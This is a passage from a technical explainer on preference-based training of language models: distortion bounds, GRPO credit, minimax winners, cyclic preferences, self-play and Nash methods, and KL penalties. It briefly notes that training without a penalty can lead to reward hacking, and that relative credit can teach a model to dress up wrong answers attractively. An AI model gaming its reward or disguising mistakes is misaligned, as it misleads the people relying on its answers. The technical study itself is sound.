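3. The fraction m is chosen so that the special response wins exactly half of its comparisons, which requires m × tanh(k/2) = (1 − m) × tanh(kε/2). For small ε, the right-hand side is close to (1 − m)kε/2.
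4. The average utility is m for the special response and (1 − m)ε for each of the others. By the equation in step 3, the ratio between them is close to D(k).

Each response now has an even chance of winning any comparison, so no method can tell which response is special. With k = 10 and ε = 0.01, the minority is 4.8% of the population, and the special response is worth five times as much on average as any other. The absolute loss is about 0.04, because all the averages are low. In the example with A and B, the ratio is only 3.3, but the absolute loss is 0.28.

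#### Which methods come close

A minimax winner achieves the best possible guarantee. The proof uses an inequality that holds for all utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

tanh(k(u − v)/2) ≤ (k/2)u − tanh(k/2)v.

No policy beats a minimax winner on average, so the winner's expected label is at least zero even against the policy with the highest average utility. Let U be the minimax winner's average utility and U* the highest achievable. Averaging the inequality gives 0 ≤ (k/2)U − tanh(k/2)U*, so U*/U is at most D(k).

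Without a penalty, RLHF with a reward model concentrates on the response with the highest Borda score. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove that the Borda and Copeland rules both have distortion of at most 2D(k), and that neither can guarantee much lower distortion for large k. In the worst case, then, the Copeland rule, which keeps only the majority's verdict, does about as well as the Borda rule, which averages the labels, even though Copeland discards much of the information in them.

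The results are less favourable to reward models when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with k. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces this growth to a mismatch between the distribution of responses people compare and the distribution the reference model generates. When the two match, distortion grows only in proportion to k.

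#### How much the theory says about real users

These theorems assume that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, so they cannot settle whether strength of preference can be compared between people. They also assume that strong preferences produce consistent verdicts. But a careful annotator with a mild preference may be more consistent than a hurried one with a strong preference, and would then have more influence on the result.

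Some evidence suggests that losses can be much smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then tested the results on held-out ratings. They compared Nash learning, which aims for a minimax winner over the whole population, with their own method, which can serve different coffees to different groups. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their method. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than choosing among all possible answers to a question, but the result suggests that part of the loss comes from giving everyone the same thing. If half of users want one response and half want another, any single mixture of the two satisfies people half the time on average, while a policy conditioned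 on who is asking can satisfy everyone.

Collecting more information from each person can also help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to recover the range of preferences in a population. The time someone takes to choose may indicate how strongly they prefer their choice.

### The best of a bad group

A response earns credit relative to what the policy currently writes. If a judge ranks four wrong answers, the least bad one gets an advantage of 1, just as the best of four excellent answers would. A verifier would mark all four wrong, so the policy would learn nothing from the group under GRPO. Relative credit is useful early in training, when a weak model may not yet produce any right answers. But it can teach a model to present its mistakes more attractively. A developer could reduce this risk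 by telling the judge to declare a tie between unacceptable answers.

A response with a high win margin can still lose probability, because the gradient on its logit is its probability times its margin. The logit of a common response therefore moves faster than that of a rare response with the same margin. In this example, Excellent beats Decent, and both beat Poor. The last column shows the result of one expected update with step size 1.

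| Response | Probability | Win margin | Push on logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.039 |
| Decent | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.761 |
| Poor | 0.26 | −0.74 | −0.19 | 0.200 |

Excellent beats everything else, but its probability falls slightly because Decent's logit rises four times as fast. Yu searched 200,000 random combinations of rewards and policies and found that the total probability of the best responses fell in 3.2% of them.

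Training on raw scores also pushes common responses harder, but a high enough score can make up for a response being rare. If the scores were 10, 1 and 0, the policy's average would be 1.1. Decent would score below average, so its logit would fall, while Excellent's would rise by 0.36. With comparisons, Excellent's credit can never exceed 1, however good it is. But Decent's margin is the probability of Poor minus the probability of Excellent, so it shrinks as Poor becomes less likely and turns negative once Poor is less likely than Excellent.

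## Where repeated updates lead

Excellent's probability recovers if training continues. With step size 1, a fresh frozen copy at every update and no penalty, it falls from 4% to 3.5% over the first six updates. It returns to 4% after 14 updates and passes 50% after 36.

### When the verdicts fit a consistent order

Yu proves a result that explains this recovery. Yu assumes that every response has a fixed quality, the judge always picks the better response, and the policy is a softmax updated in very small steps.

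1. The expected update is zero only if all the responses that the policy writes are equally good. Otherwise, the best of them has a positive margin and its logit rises.
2. Suppose that they are equally good, but a better response exists. If a small probability ε moves to the better response, its margin is 1 − ε and the others have margins of −ε. Its probability then grows, so the policy does not return to where it was.
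3. If the policy writes only the best responses and ε moves to a worse one, the worse one has a margin of −(1 − ε) and its logit falls.

Therefore, only policies that put all their probability on the best responses are stable. But the result does not rule out temporary falls in the probability of those responses, like the ones Yu found by random search. In one case, two equally good best responses start with a combined probability of about 6%, while the second-best response has 68%, and the combined probability of the best two falls at first.

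The policy can also take very long to move away from a mediocre response. The plain gradient multiplies each margin by the response's probability, so a rare response with probability ε gains probability at a rate proportional to ε². If the policy writes the better of two responses once in a million times, it needs about 500,000 expected updates with step size 1 before the two are equally likely. In practice, only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 would contain the better response.

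A *multiplicative update* leaves out the extra factor. It adds the margin, times a step size η, directly to the logit:

new π(y) = π(y) e^(ηW(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best response has the largest margin, so its probability rises at every update. With η = 1, Excellent passes one half after four updates, and the one-in-a-million response does so after 14. Swamy and colleagues point out that PPO and similar algorithms approximate this kind of update. However, no algorithm can reinforce a response that the policy never samples.

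### Cycles and minimax winners

When preferences form a cycle, no single response is best. A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the classic example, in which one type of annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the three types are equally common, two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

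A *minimax winner*, or von Neumann winner, is a policy π* that no other policy beats on average, so that J(π*, π) ≥ 0 for every π. It can be a mixture of responses. With finitely many responses, one always exists:

1. Let v be the highest margin that any policy can guarantee against its worst opponent, which is the maximum over π of the minimum over μ of J(π, μ).
2. Let u be the lowest margin to which an opponent can hold every policy, which is the minimum over μ of the maximum over π. Because J(π, μ) = −J(μ, π), this is the same problem with the signs reversed, so u = −v.
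3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives u = v. Both are therefore zero, and the policy that guarantees v never has a negative margin.

If one response beats every other response, the policy that always writes it is the only minimax winner, because any other policy loses to it on average. This holds even if the other responses beat one another in cycles.

In a cycle of three responses, the winning mixture gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example with 100 delegates and four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The fourth proposal loses to both A and C by 80 votes and gets no weight. The winning mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. C needs four times B's weight so that A's 10-vote loss to C offsets its 40-vote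 win over B.

The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Kreweras proposed it in 1965 and Fishburn developed it in 1984, under the name *maximal lotteries*. Dudík and others introduced the name "von Neumann winner" in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), a paper about a learner that repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins.

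Users may not want a mixture, because it can give a different kind of answer each time they ask the same question. In the example with three types of annotator, the winner produces each response a third of the time, so a given user has only a 70% chance of seeing their favourite in three draws. Pásztor and colleagues propose also training the model to improve on its own first answer. In this example, successive improvements go through the whole cycle, so every user sees their favourite within three tries.

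### An update in rock-paper-scissors

A minimax winner always exists, but training may not reach it. Suppose the policy outputs Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Rock beats Scissors and loses to Paper, so its margin is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The table shows one multiplicative update with step size 1.

| Response | Probability | Win margin | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
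| Rock | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.443 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.397 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.160 |

The minimax winner is the equal mixture. The product of the three probabilities is a convenient measure of closeness to it, because the product reaches its maximum of 0.037 when all three are equal. This update lowers the product from 0.030 to 0.028, so it moves the policy away from the minimax winner.

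Each update multiplies the product of the three probabilities by e^(ηS) / Z³, where S is the sum of the three margins. In this game S is zero, so the update divides the product by Z³. Z is the policy's average of e^(ηW(y)). Since the policy's average of W(y) is zero and the exponential curve bends upwards, Z is greater than 1, and the product falls, unless every margin is zero. Here Z is 1.021.

At step size 1, a policy near the equal mixture circles it about once every 12 updates, and its distance from the mixture grows by 15% per update. At step size 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.17% per update, or about 20% per circle. In the limit of tiny steps, the policy follows a closed loop around the mixture without spiraling inward or outward.

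The plain policy gradient also spirals outwards, although the product can rise on some updates. A better measure of this spiral is the sum of the three values 1/π(y), multiplied by the cube root of the product. It is lowest at the equal mixture and rises at every update, from 3.211 to 3.217 on the first.

### Self-Play Preference Optimization

A policy that keeps circling the winner can still be close to it when averaged over updates. *Self-Play Preference Optimization* (SPO), which Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on this.

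Earlier methods for finding a minimax winner trained two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues show that a single policy is enough. If two identical policies play each other and use the same learning algorithm, then by antisymmetry each faces the same problem, so they make the same update at every step and remain identical. Training one policy against its own frozen copy therefore gives the same result.

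The main theorem concerns *regret*, which is how much more the best fixed policy would have scored than the learner against the same sequence of opponents. In self-play, the learner's opponent at each step is its own current policy, so its score is always zero. After T updates, its regret is therefore T times the largest margin that any policy has against the average of those T policies. If regret grows more slowly than T, as many standard algorithms ensure, this margin shrinks to zero.

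For the multiplicative update with a suitable step size, no response y can beat the average policy by a margin of more than

√(2 log(1/π₁(y)) / T),

where π₁ is the starting policy. In rock-paper-scissors with the starting probabilities above, the limit after 1,000 updates is 0.057, which corresponds to a win rate just under 53%. Language models start from much smaller probabilities. If a long answer has a starting probability of e^(−100), it takes 20,000 updates to bring the limit down to 0.1. Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, close to 1/T, for the case where one policy clearly beats all the others.

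The guarantee covers the average of all the policies, not the last one. Using that average would mean saving every version of the model and picking one at random for each prompt. The practical version of SPO instead returns the single policy that does best on validation data, which the guarantee does not cover.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the policy with several opponents at once, including earlier versions of that policy, partly to reduce oscillation. Without a penalty, the paper's guarantee again covers the average policy, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

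#### Experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. They compared it with a method that keeps retraining a reward model on new comparisons. The two methods used the same learning algorithm, except for the source of the rewards. SPO compared each attempt with a queue of 10 to 1,000 recent ones.

In the first test, the combined preferences of three groups of simulated people formed a cycle over three options. Averaged over 50 million training steps, SPO's choices almost exactly matched the minimax winner for a range of group sizes. The policy trained on a reward model typically ended up choosing a single option.

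In the second test, a four-legged robot walked to a point on a plane, and each final position lost to positions in a 45-degree slice ahead of it. The preference also favoured moving away from the centre, up to a distance of 10. As training went on, the robot's final position kept moving round a circle of about that radius, the same cycling as in rock-paper-scissors but in a much larger problem. The average policy over training covered all directions, as a minimax winner should, but each individual policy favoured some directions.

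When the experimenters randomly reversed some of the verdicts to simulate noisy preferences, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many noisy verdicts, while SPO uses each batch directly.

In the test of non-Markovian preferences, the judge preferred attempts with the most total reward, as long as the reward from the last quarter stayed below a limit. Scoring each step on its own cannot express this preference. A robot that keeps a steady pace can earn at most four times the limit. SPO consistently earned more by moving fast early and slowing down at the end, which the reward-model method often failed to do.

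Yu later compared SPO with a method that judges attempts from many points in time, instead of giving every step the result of the whole attempt. On LunarLander, SPO's final return was 102 and the other method's was 262. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, SPO averaged 2,564 and the other method 1,881, but the results varied too much between runs to show which was better.

### Can the last policy converge?

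Developers usually want to release the model they have at the end of training, so the average is of limited use. The policy circles because each update responds to a slightly outdated opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy moves towards Paper because it writes Rock too often, but by the time Paper is common, the best reply is Scissors. Several methods correct this by updating against an estimate of the opponent's next policy.

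An *extragradient* method first makes a trial update, measures the margins against the trial policy, and then applies those margins to the original policy. In the example above, the trial policy is 0.443, 0.397 and 0.160. The margins against it are −0.236, 0.283 and −0.046, and applying them to the original probabilities gives 0.401, 0.405 and 0.194. The product rises from 0.030 to 0.0315, so this time the policy moves towards the equal mixture.

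*Optimistic* updates have a similar effect without a trial policy. They add η(2W_now − W_previous) to each logit, on the assumption that the margins will keep changing as they did last time.

A *proximal* update uses the margins against the new policy itself, so it requires solving an equation with the new policy on both sides. In rock-paper-scissors, Z is now less than 1, so the product rises at any step size. Tiapkin and colleagues' self-play method builds on proximal updates in a game with a penalty.

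*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the guarantees of several methods. The table gives the number of updates each method needs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, before no response can beat the policy by more than δ.

| Method | Updates needed | Policy covered | Inner optimisation at each update? |
|---|---|---|---|
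| Mirror descent (multiplicative update) | 1/δ² | Average | No |
| ONPO (optimistic) | 1/δ | Average | Yes |
| MPO (repeatedly moves the reference model) | 1/δ² | Last | Yes |
| EGPO (extragradient) | 1/δ | Last | No |
| Optimistic multiplicative update | log(1/δ), after an initial period | Last | No |

MPO and EGPO reach the minimax winner through games with a penalty. MPO centres the penalty on a moving reference model, while EGPO makes it very weak. The last row is Chen and colleagues' own result and needs no penalty. The policy may still oscillate at first, but after this initial period its distance from a minimax winner shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each update.

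That result depends on a strong assumption, that some minimax winner gives every response a positive probability. The assumption holds for rock-paper-scissors but fails if one possible response loses to all the others, because every minimax winner gives that response zero probability. A language model's possible responses include gibberish, so the assumption cannot hold for the full set. It might hold approximately once training has removed the bad responses. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result that requires only that the minimax winner be unique, but its bounds can be exponentially worse.

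The theorem also assumes exact win margins and a separate logit for every response. Its bound on the initial period grows rapidly when the winner includes rare responses, typically with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 64. Chen and colleagues report that experiments with neural networks support the method, but they also cite a proof that no single bound on convergence time holds for all games. Even with two options, the last policy can take arbitrarily long to converge under a broad class of algorithms that includes theirs.

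Theory therefore gives good reason to expect that looking ahead helps, but no guarantee yet covers a full-sized language model trained on sampled verdicts without a penalty.

### How often are preferences cyclic?

All this matters only if real preferences contain cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. People do not rank responses at random, so this does not show that real preferences contain cycles. Any cycle rules out a perfect reward function, but a cycle among poor responses does not affect the minimax winner if one response beats every other response.

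Elections usually have one candidate who would beat each of the others head to head. *BallotRank* (2026) finds such a candidate in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States. The same was true of only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting site, though some of the remaining polls may have had ties instead of cycles.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to AI training. Professional designers compared all six pairs of four AI-generated images for each prompt, with five designers judging each of nine criteria. No designer's own verdicts contained a cycle, although the instructions to continue until the ranking was settled may have encouraged consistency. Majority verdicts sometimes formed cycles, but for all nine criteria the rate was at or below the 21% of prompts expected from random rankings.

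Pásztor and colleagues found more cycles in a larger set. For each prompt, they compared 20 responses by a vote among five models they had trained to judge helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least one cycle appeared for 57% of prompts. Random votes on 20 responses would almost always produce a cycle, so the preferences were far from random. Some of the cycles may come from errors by the models, whose accuracies ranged from 59% to 78%.

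Language-model judges vary widely in how often their preferences form cycles. Xu and colleagues tested them on sets of three responses to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo gave cyclic verdicts in 4% to 8.5% of cases, most often when the three models that wrote the responses were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. Newer judges may be more consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation for such cycles. A language model may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself, and pooling its repeated answers then creates a cycle, as with the three types of annotator.

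Cycles are probably more common late in training, when the policy writes mostly good responses of similar quality, but they may also do less harm then. If each response in a cycle beats the next only 51% of the time, a policy that settles on any one of them loses to its strongest rival only 51% of the time. Circling is a more serious problem when large groups of users want clearly different things, because the final policy may favour whichever group's preference happened to be ahead when training stopped.

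## The effect of a penalty for leaving the reference model

Training on win margins alone can take a policy far from the model it started as, and when preferences are cyclic the policy may never settle. Developers often subtract from the objective a penalty of strength β that grows as the policy departs from the reference model, π_ref. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this. A preference model may be most accurate on responses like those the reference model writes, because they often make up its training data, and developers may want to stay close to a model they know to be safe. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds that training without a penalty often leads to reward hacking, less varied answers and made-up content.

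### Two directions of divergence

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose value depends on which policy comes first:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ_y π_ref(y) log(π_ref(y)/π(y))

KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π) are both zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model π_ref writes answer a 10% of the time and answer b 90%, and training produces a policy π that writes only a. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is log 10, or about 2.3, while KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite because π never writes b and the reference model sometimes does.

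Papers name the two directions of the KL divergence inconsistently, so it is safer to identify them by formula. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse divergence, while Zeng and colleagues call it the forward one. Vojnovic and Yun call it the direct one and use "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π).

### What GRPO's penalty does

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO's penalty as an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref). For each sampled response, let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). The penalty is

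D = ρ − log ρ − 1.

If y is sampled from the current policy, the mean of ρ is Σ π_ref(y) = 1, so the mean of D equals the mean of −log ρ, which is KL(π‖π_ref). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists D as the k3 estimator and notes that it is never negative, whereas −log ρ can be negative for a single sample.

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, however, and here the estimate goes wrong. The code differentiates D for the sampled responses but ignores the effect of θ on which responses come up. As *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) explains, the gradient of an average differs from the average of the gradients when the sampling distribution itself depends on θ. What the code computes is

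∇D = (1 − ρ) ∇log π(y).

The 1 acts like a constant baseline and averages to zero. The rest averages to −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). So GRPO estimates KL(π‖π_ref), but its updates reduce KL(π_ref‖π). Vojnovic and Yun, who worked this out, could not tell whether the designers intended it.

The correct gradient for KL(π‖π_ref) has the weight log(π/π_ref) in place of 1 − ρ. A positive weight lowers a response's log-probability, and a negative one raises it:

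| π(y)/π_ref(y) | Weight for KL(π‖π_ref) | Weight in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 |

GRPO's penalty barely resists making a response more common, since the weight never reaches 1. But it pushes very hard against dropping a response.

A simple correction is to multiply D by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when sampled. This ratio equals 1 at sampling, but its gradient supplies the missing term.

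Shah and colleagues tested several versions of the penalty on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics with a verifier. Subtracting log(π/π_ref) from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced better models than the versions with biased gradients, including on science questions outside the training subject. GRPO's version trained stably despite its bias. Putting log(π/π_ref) directly in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it adds noise without penalizing departure from the reference model, and several runs that used it became unstable.

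### The policy that training leaves unchanged

With GRPO's penalty and groups of two, the total credit of a response is

W(y) − β(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y)).

For a softmax policy, the expected push on a logit is the response's probability times the gap between its credit and the average credit. That average is zero, because W averages to zero and π_ref/π averages to 1. The policy therefore stays put only if every response it writes has zero credit. Multiplying by π(y)/β and rearranging gives Vojnovic and Yun's condition:

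(1 − W(y)/β) π(y) = π_ref(y).

They derive it by constrained optimisation of GRPO's objective. The policy appears on both sides, since W(y) depends on what the policy writes.

The condition limits the policy in two ways. First, π_ref(y) is positive, so W(y) must be less than β. At β = 0.04, every response wins less than 52% of the time against the policy, even if preferences are cyclic, so the policy is close to a minimax winner. Second, W(y) is at least −1, so π(y) is at least β/(1 + β) times π_ref(y). At β = 0.04 this minimum is π_ref(y)/26, so if half of the reference model's answers are bad, the policy gives bad answers at least 1.9% of the time, however clearly the judge rejects them.

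#### Two possible answers

With two answers, the condition has an exact solution. Let p = π(a), q = π_ref(a), and let γ be the probability that a beats b minus the probability that b beats a, with γ > 0. The policy writes b with probability 1 − p, so W(a) = γ(1 − p), and the condition becomes

β(p − q) = γp(1 − p).

This is a quadratic equation in p. With k = β/γ, its solution is

p = ½ [1 − k + √((1 − k)² + 4kq)].

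Only the ratio k = β/γ matters, so weakening the preference has the same effect as strengthening the penalty. For q = 0.1 and β = 0.04, a certain preference (γ = 1) gives k = 0.04 and p = ½(0.96 + √0.9376) = 0.964. A 60% preference (γ = 0.2) gives k = 0.2 and p = ½(0.8 + √0.72) = 0.824.

A correct penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) gives a different answer. The credit becomes W(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which must be equal for a and b at the optimum. Since W(a) − W(b) = γ, the odds of a over b are the reference odds multiplied by exp(γ/β). With γ = 0.2 and β = 0.04, this factor is e⁵, or about 148, so reference odds of 1 to 9 become about 16.5 to 1.

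| How often a beats b | γ | π(a), GRPO's penalty | π(a), KL(π‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 0.661 | 0.575 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.824 | 0.943 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.964 | above 0.999999 |

In this example GRPO's penalty lets weak preferences move the policy slightly further and holds it back more when preferences are strong.

The two penalties also have very different effects on rare answers. Suppose answer a always wins but the reference model writes it about once in 10¹³ attempts. The resting policy writes it less than 1% of the time with KL(π‖π_ref), but 96% of the time with GRPO's penalty, under which p is always at least 1 − β/γ, however small q is. In a real run, the policy would reach neither result because it would never sample answer a.

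#### Very large groups

When GRPO uses scores in very large groups, the same example gives 0.999. Let Δ be the gap between the scores of a and b. The advantage of a is (1 − p)Δ divided by the standard deviation, which is Δ√(p(1 − p)). Δ cancels, and the condition becomes

β(p − q) = √(p(1 − p)).

A gap of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a gap of 100, and γ doesn't appear in the formula. This holds only if each answer has a fixed score. Vojnovic and Yun allow random rewards elsewhere in the paper, but the formula leaves out that noise, which would add to the standard deviation and stop Δ from cancelling. With fixed scores, the better answer always wins, so the corresponding figure for pairs is 0.964.

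Dividing win rates by their standard deviation causes the same problem. If a judge prefers response a 60% of the time, the average labels in a very large group approach 0.2(1 − p) and −0.2p, with a standard deviation of 0.2√(p(1 − p)). The division cancels the factor of 0.2, and the policy ends at p = 0.999. Without the division, it ends at p = 0.824 for every group size.

Correcting the penalty while keeping the division creates another problem. At β = 0.04 and q = 0.1, the penalty never balances the reward, and p goes to 1. At β = 1, they balance at two points, near 0.45 and 0.97. The sign of the gradient shows that the upper one is a tipping point, although Vojnovic and Yun describe both as maximising the objective. A policy that starts below the tipping point settles near 0.45, and one that starts above it goes to 1.

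### Nash learning from human feedback

Pairs with the corrected penalty lead to the solution of a game that Munos and colleagues had already proposed, called *Nash learning from human feedback*. Two policies compete, and each pays for leaving the reference model. The first player's payoff is

P(π beats π') − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π'‖π_ref).

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes this to the shape of the penalty, which makes the payoff strictly concave in the first policy and strictly convex in the second. Each policy then has a single best reply. If there were two equilibria, both of their policies would be best replies to the same opponent, which is impossible. The game is symmetric, so both players use the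 same policy:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Standard RLHF has the same formula with a score r(y) in place of the win rate, and there one can simply calculate the answer. Here the policy appears on both sides. The payoff also uses win rates, which vary half as much as margins, so a given β is twice as strong as in the earlier examples.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why substituting a guess into the right-hand side may not give the equilibrium. Let the reference probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let β be 0.1, which corresponds to 0.2 on the margin scale. Substituting the reference policy gives Paper a probability of 0.78, and substituting that result gives Scissors 0.87. The equilibrium probabilities are 0.326, 0.386 and 0.288.

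Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids these swings by taking small steps against a blend of the current policy and the reference model. After T updates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the last policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), so averaging over old versions is unnecessary. The bound falls slowly when the penalty is weak, taking about 50,000 updates to reach 0.1 at β = 0.04. In a summarisation test, a version with a small share of the reference model in the blend beat plain self-play in 59% of comparisons, while a model trained only against the reference model did so in 21%. The experimenters did not tune the methods separately, so this is only mild support for blending.

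### Learning the equilibrium from verdicts

The Nash-MD bound assumes that the algorithm is given every win rate. In practice, it has to estimate them from comparisons of responses that some policy generated.

A penalty can make the equilibrium easier to learn. Lee and colleagues study a learner that estimates the preferences and then plays the equilibrium of its estimate. Their bound on how far the learner falls short of the true equilibrium is proportional to the square of the estimation error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. Without a penalty, halving the error only halves the bound. The result holds for any strongly convex penalty, not just KL, and the total shortfall over T rounds grows only about as fast as (log T)². However, the result assumes a particular form of preference function and responses varied enough to reveal all of its parameters. *When Greedy Sampling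 Explores* (2026) studies the same kind of learner under a KL penalty and removes the bound's dependence on the eluder dimension, a common measure of how hard a class of functions is to explore.

A weak penalty brings back the problem of rare responses. Under the equilibrium formula, training may need to raise the odds of one response over another by a factor of up to e^(1/β), which is 72 billion at β = 0.04. A response could therefore matter a great deal at the equilibrium but almost never appear in samples.

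Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, turn this into a lower bound for INPO, a standard method that repeatedly samples from its current policy and updates on the verdicts. They construct a problem in which INPO, with n samples in each of T rounds, stays a fixed distance from the equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

4n(T + 1) ≤ δe^(1/(4β)).

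For δ = ½, this allows about 65 samples at β = 0.04 and 9 billion at β = 0.01. The paper's own method, ENPO, removes the exponential factor with two changes. An extra term keeps each new policy close to the last one, and a second policy searches for opponents on which there is little information in the data so far. The theoretical version needs rapidly growing batches. The total shortfall of another version, BENPO, grows only with log T, but BENPO must solve a full game in every round.

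Nan and colleagues write that one earlier logarithmic result avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β but requires a linear model of preferences. They write that two others, including Lee and colleagues', still have that dependence under a KL penalty. Lee and colleagues' stated bound grows only in proportion to 1/β, so the exponential factor may come from their measure of how varied the responses are.

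The lower bound describes a worst case, and INPO can do well at penalties far inside the range where the bound applies. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. At β = 0.0025, INPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.6% to 45.8%, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. A practical version of ENPO reached 47.9% at its best setting, which used a quarter of that penalty and steps eight times as large. INPO's win rate at that setting was 26.8%. The extra term and the search were both present, so the comparison doesn't show how much exploration contributed. The training verdicts also came from a reward model that scores each response, so they contained no cycles.

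All of these methods seek the equilibrium for one set of preferences. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instead seek a policy that does well under every set of preferences close to the estimate, because a slim majority may be noise.

### Do the formulas describe real training?

Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping, assume that training reaches an exact optimum, and require that the policy generate only responses the reference model could also generate. The floor on π(y) also requires that the policy can still generate every response the reference model can.

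Ignoring clipping is often harmless, because Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* makes one update per batch by default, and clipping then has no effect. Assuming exact optimisation is much less realistic, because runs stop early and all prompts share the same parameters. Full support holds in theory, since a language model gives every possible response some probability, but a finite sample can miss rare responses. If a response has a probability of 10% under the reference model and 0.1% under the policy, GRPO pushes its probability up strongly, but only when the response is sampled, which happens about once in a thousand samples. Rarer responses may never be sampled, so the floor of 1/26 may not hold for them in practice.

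The formulas also treat a response as a single action, whereas common software applies the penalty token by token. The gradient of GRPO's penalty then resembles the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) for each next token, but with the preceding tokens sampled from the current policy. The closed forms are therefore exact for one-token answers such as "yes" and "no", but only a rough guide for longer ones.

In practice, the penalty is often absent. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of β = 0.04 in Hugging Face's TRL library, but the default is now 0, and with that setting the library doesn't load a reference model. Hugging Face explains that several studies found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO. TRL offers the correction to the penalty's gradient as an option that is off by default. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* also gives a default of 0, while EasyDeL, another library, sets 0.04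 in its source code. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with β = 0.001. At that strength, the 60% preference in the two-answer example raises the probability of answer *a* from 10% to 99.6%, so the penalty restrains the policy only when the judge is almost indifferent.

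## Mistakes by the judge

These formulas don't account for the judge's mistakes. Two judges that are each wrong on a quarter of pairs can affect training very differently, because some errors cancel out over many comparisons while others consistently push the policy in one direction.

### Which errors cancel

Let c be the correct label for a pair y and y'. The table gives the average label after each kind of error, where ℓ is +1 if y is longer than y' and −1 if it is shorter.

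| Error | Average label | Expected update |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flips at rate ε | (1 − 2ε)c | Smaller, same direction |
| Flips at rate q, highest for close pairs | (1 − 2q)c | Gives close pairs less weight |
| First position decides a share β of verdicts, in random order | (1 − β)c | Smaller, same direction |
| Length decides a share β of verdicts | (1 − β)c + βℓ | Partly rewards length |

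If the judge flips each label independently with a probability of 25%, the expected update halves. The noise in each label does not shrink with the update, because every label is still +1 or −1. For eight responses with a strict order, half of the variance in their advantages then comes from the flips.

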